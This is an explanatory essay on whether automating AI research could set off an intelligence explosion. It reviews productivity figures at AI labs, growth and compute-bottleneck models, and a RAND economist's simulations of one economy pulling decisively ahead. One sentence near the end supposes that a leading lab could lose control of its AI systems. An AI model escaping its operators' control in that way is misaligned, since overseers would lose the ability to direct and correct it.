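By May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved, up from a few per cent in January 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic itself supplied both figures.

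Choosing what to work on is harder to automate than writing code, but models have improved at that too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. However, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

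The speed-up in AI progress that came with reasoning models is weak evidence that the research loop is operating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April 2024, ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code.

It is also unclear how much the automation has sped up research. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers very likely an overestimate. Anthropic said that doubling its overall rate of progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would have nearly doubled the pace of progress. The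 two estimates probably differ so much because they make different assumptions about how far slow experiments and other bottlenecks hold back faster staff.

### When the research loop speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues model a lab in which AI does all the research. The quality of its software, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder discoveries become as the software improves. Better software runs more AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1.

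Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values from 1.2 to 1.9. With their average figures, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

When the leader's software had doubled in quality for the ninth time, a rival four and a half months behind on the same path would have software only a thirtieth as good. This assumes that the rival copied nothing and the leader never ran short of chips.

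The estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have come from chips. But they mostly leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, which could make the true value higher. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time.

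AI research is not yet fully automated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close it is, even so, to a self-sustaining loop in which each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce the next. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so the paper assumes that 15 per cent more effort raises efficiency by about 15 per cent. That gain raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

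The gain so far has been below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold rise over the same range. The paper forecasts that the gain per point will keep growing, so the loop could still pass the threshold soon.

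Tasks that only people can do may also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be completed. More efficient software supplies more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, while more capable software also reduces the number of tasks left to people. A lab with millions of AI researchers could therefore still have to wait for a few human researchers to finish their tasks.

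### Whether experiments run short of chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a lab suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, they might spend most of their time queuing to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a standard production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

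F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

- If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes. Research effort can grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips, because enough clever planning makes up for missing experiments.
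- If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Extra labour always helps, but by less and less.
- If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the maximum pace of research for a lab that gets unlimited AI researchers but no new chips. If researchers and computing power are weighted equally, the maximum is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the present pace, where σ (assumed to be below 1) measures how easily one can be substituted for the other.

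| σ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

An estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at about 0.7, which would cap AI progress at five or six times today's pace.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they looked at how much labs had increased compute per employee in response. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that a 10 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with about 28 per cent more compute per employee. This suggests that labs can easily substitute researchers for chips.

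They then allowed for the growing size of experiments. If an idea has to be tried on something close to a frontier model, a lab's real input is the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, and each one has become more expensive even as computing has become cheaper. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

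The data are not enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio also looks doubtful, because in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on other research as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

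Forethought thinks chips limit progress less than the manufacturing figure suggests. Economists estimate σ from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changes by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers in one survey was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers may be able to learn what they need from small experiments.

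Forethought also points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for a decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, which is good evidence against the idea that progress depends strictly on the number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence that a lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep making progress, because many of the decade's improvements helped only in larger training runs. Labs were also adding staff quickly during that period.

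Forethought concludes that a limited supply of chips probably wouldn't stop the research loop early on but could well do so later. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### Chips against better software

Once AI does the research, a lab's chips supply both inputs, since some run the experiments and others run the AI researchers. A lab with five times as many chips as its rival, and equally good software, has five times as much of each input, so Whitfill and Wu's formula gives it five times the research effort for any value of σ. σ matters when the lab with fewer chips has the better software.

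Suppose Lab A has five times Lab B's chips, but B's software runs ten times as many AI researchers on each chip. B then has twice A's research labour, say 10,000 units to 5,000, and a fifth of its compute for experiments, 1 unit to 5. With equal weights on both inputs, the formula gives:

| σ | Which lab does more research |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | A, by 4.6 times |
| 1 | A, by 1.6 times |
| 2.58 | B, by 2 times |

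A lab with better software can overtake a rival with more chips unless compute limits research, in which case the rival stays ahead even if its software is much worse.

B does better if its software also cuts the compute each experiment needs to a tenth. It can then run twice as many experiments as A and do twice as much research at any value of σ. So the ranking of the two labs may depend less on σ than on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If they do, the lower compute requirement doesn't help B, because its frontier models grow as fast as its software improves.

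Few labs are likely to have a tenfold advantage in software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold advantage would be a lead of about two years. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months, and a software lead of that length would be worth a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. That could make up for the difference in compute between OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much, but not for the nearly threefold difference between OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It would not come close to making up for the difference between OpenAI and a university with a thousandth of its chips. Even if chips don't limit research, the research loop might change which of the leading labs is first without letting anyone much smaller join them.

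### From revenue to chips

Better AI models bring in more revenue, which companies can use to buy chips that better software alone would not provide. They can then use those chips to train still more capable models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this revenue loop in its fullest economic model, where it can produce accelerating progress even if AI contributes nothing to research. According to the paper, the loop would probably be slower than the research loop when it works through the whole economy, but its effect is already obvious for a single company.

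The research loop could also run without the revenue loop. Computers can quickly check whether a change makes an algorithm faster, so AI may become extremely good at improving algorithms before it gets better at the harder-to-check work that most customers pay for. A lab in that position would have rapidly improving algorithms but no extra income to buy chips.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, combines the two loops in a model of two competing economies. Sytsma is an economist at RAND. By a decisive economic advantage he means a state of affairs in which the leader's gains keep feeding further gains, until the follower can no longer restore the balance by investing or changing its policies. He separates this from political or military domination, which an economic lead might or might not bring. The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

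- **Technology**, or how good each side's AI is. This gap grows when the leader runs more AI than the follower and learns from doing so. It shrinks as the follower imitates the leader, unless better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap feeds itself.
- **Deployment**, or how widely each side puts AI to work. This gap grows when the leader's AI is better, and shrinks as the leader's market fills up and the follower adopts AI too. A shortage of chips also slows it whenever the leader's edge in deployment is larger than its edge in hardware.
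- **Hardware**, or how much AI each side has the chips and power to run. This gap grows with the difference in income, because the richer side can invest more, and shrinks as the follower builds its own capacity.

The three gaps together determine how much richer the leader is. At first, the leader also gets an outside boost in all three. Once that fades, the gaps widen only if they reinforce each other faster than they erode.

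If the technology gap feeds itself, the economies always diverge. If it doesn't, and chips are plentiful, they still diverge when

learning from deployment × effect of better AI on deployment > erosion of the technology gap × erosion of the deployment gap.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both effects on the left of the inequality are strong (0.9 each), and both gaps would otherwise erode at 0.2 a year. The product of the effects (0.81) is greater than the product of the erosion rates (0.04), so the leader pulls away even though imitation is fast. In another example, AI progress has stalled. The effects are 0.05 and 0.1, and both gaps erode at 0.25 a year. The product of the effects (0.005) is less than the product of the erosion rates (0.0625), so the follower catches up.

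When chips are scarce, reinvestment matters more. The leader then pulls away if

learning from deployment × reinvestment > erosion of the technology gap × (erosion of the hardware gap − reinvestment).

With learning at 0.2, reinvestment at 0.05 and both gaps eroding at 0.15 a year, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap closes. If reinvestment doubles to 0.1, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0075, so the gap widens. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect its lead if the leader alone can afford to relieve the shortage.

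### Four thousand simulated contests

Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years. The leader's initial push lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. To do so, it would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

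| Length of initial push | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Overall, 2,024 runs (51 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. The two economies converged in about a fifth of runs. In the rest, they diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. A longer initial push made a hundredfold gap more likely but had almost no effect on how often the economies converged.

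The 51 per cent depends on the range of values Sytsma chose for the technology gap's effect on itself, so it should not be read as a probability. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive, so that the gap fed itself, in about five-eighths of all runs. A narrower or lower range would have produced a very different figure. About 78 per cent of the runs with a positive effect reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the roughly 1,500 runs in which imitation eroded the technology gap. More than half of those 1,500 converged. In total, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap, and the technology gap fed itself in 1,942 of them. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and learning from deployment drove two.

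The top of that range is weakly supported. Sytsma started from a forecast that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that half of this progress matters to the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after imitation. The last figure is a guess about how much followers can copy, so Sytsma is also guessing the answer to the question the model is meant to examine.

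The revenue loop can produce an extreme gap without automated research, but in Sytsma's simulations it seldom did so within 20 years over the ranges tested.

### Holding back the leader

Sytsma then reran the hundredfold cases with the follower trying to stop the leader once the income gap reached fivefold. The follower uses either denial, which restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research, or containment, in which it tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

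| Policy | Technology gap feeds itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it interrupts several steps of the revenue loop. When the technology gap drives its own growth, most of these measures act too late in the chain. Strong denial then delays the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average, but it prevents that gap in about a quarter of these cases if it starts while the gap is still small.

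Sytsma concludes that when a country acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. His results support this better for self-feeding technology than for the revenue loop. In the revenue loop, strong denial worked much better than weak denial, and it worked about equally well across the earlier starting points. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

A real follower might not be able to carry out either policy. If the United States leads and China follows, China could threaten Taiwan or sabotage data centres, but it has no equivalent of the American export controls.

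### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. An economy can then add workers as fast as it can add chips, which makes a hundredfold income gap possible within 20 years. Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage could still arise if some human labour remained necessary, but a gap in AI deployment would affect income less while AI did only a small part of the work.

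He also assumes that the AI does what its operators want. A leader that lost control of its systems might lose its advantage, and one that feared losing control might slow down on purpose. He keeps the strength of each feedback fixed throughout a run, so gaps that start to widen keep widening. If imitation became easier as the gap grew, the gap could instead settle at a large but finite size. He leaves out trade, alliances and political responses.

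Treating the competitors as whole economies is the simplification that matters most to whether one company could pull away. A country buys chips out of its own income, but a lab and its rivals can also spend their investors' money. Labs' own revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Labs also put far more of their income into compute than any country would. Sytsma chose his reinvestment range to match AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of a country's output. The largest technology companies' capital spending is nearly 1 per cent of world output, towards the bottom of that range. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute, and OpenAI's compute budget for the year probably exceeds its revenue.

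Such heavy reinvestment could quickly widen a leader's advantage, but it hadn't done so among the five leading labs by the end of 2025. Their combined compute roughly quadrupled that year, and the gap between them and everyone else widened. But compute didn't become more concentrated within the group, because investors were willing to back the challengers.

The technology gap determines the outcome of most of Sytsma's runs, but there has been little sign that a country's technological lead helps it pull further ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, despite using far less compute. However, as late as March 2026, AI was completing only 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision, so nearly all of this evidence comes from before automated research could have had much effect on the gap.
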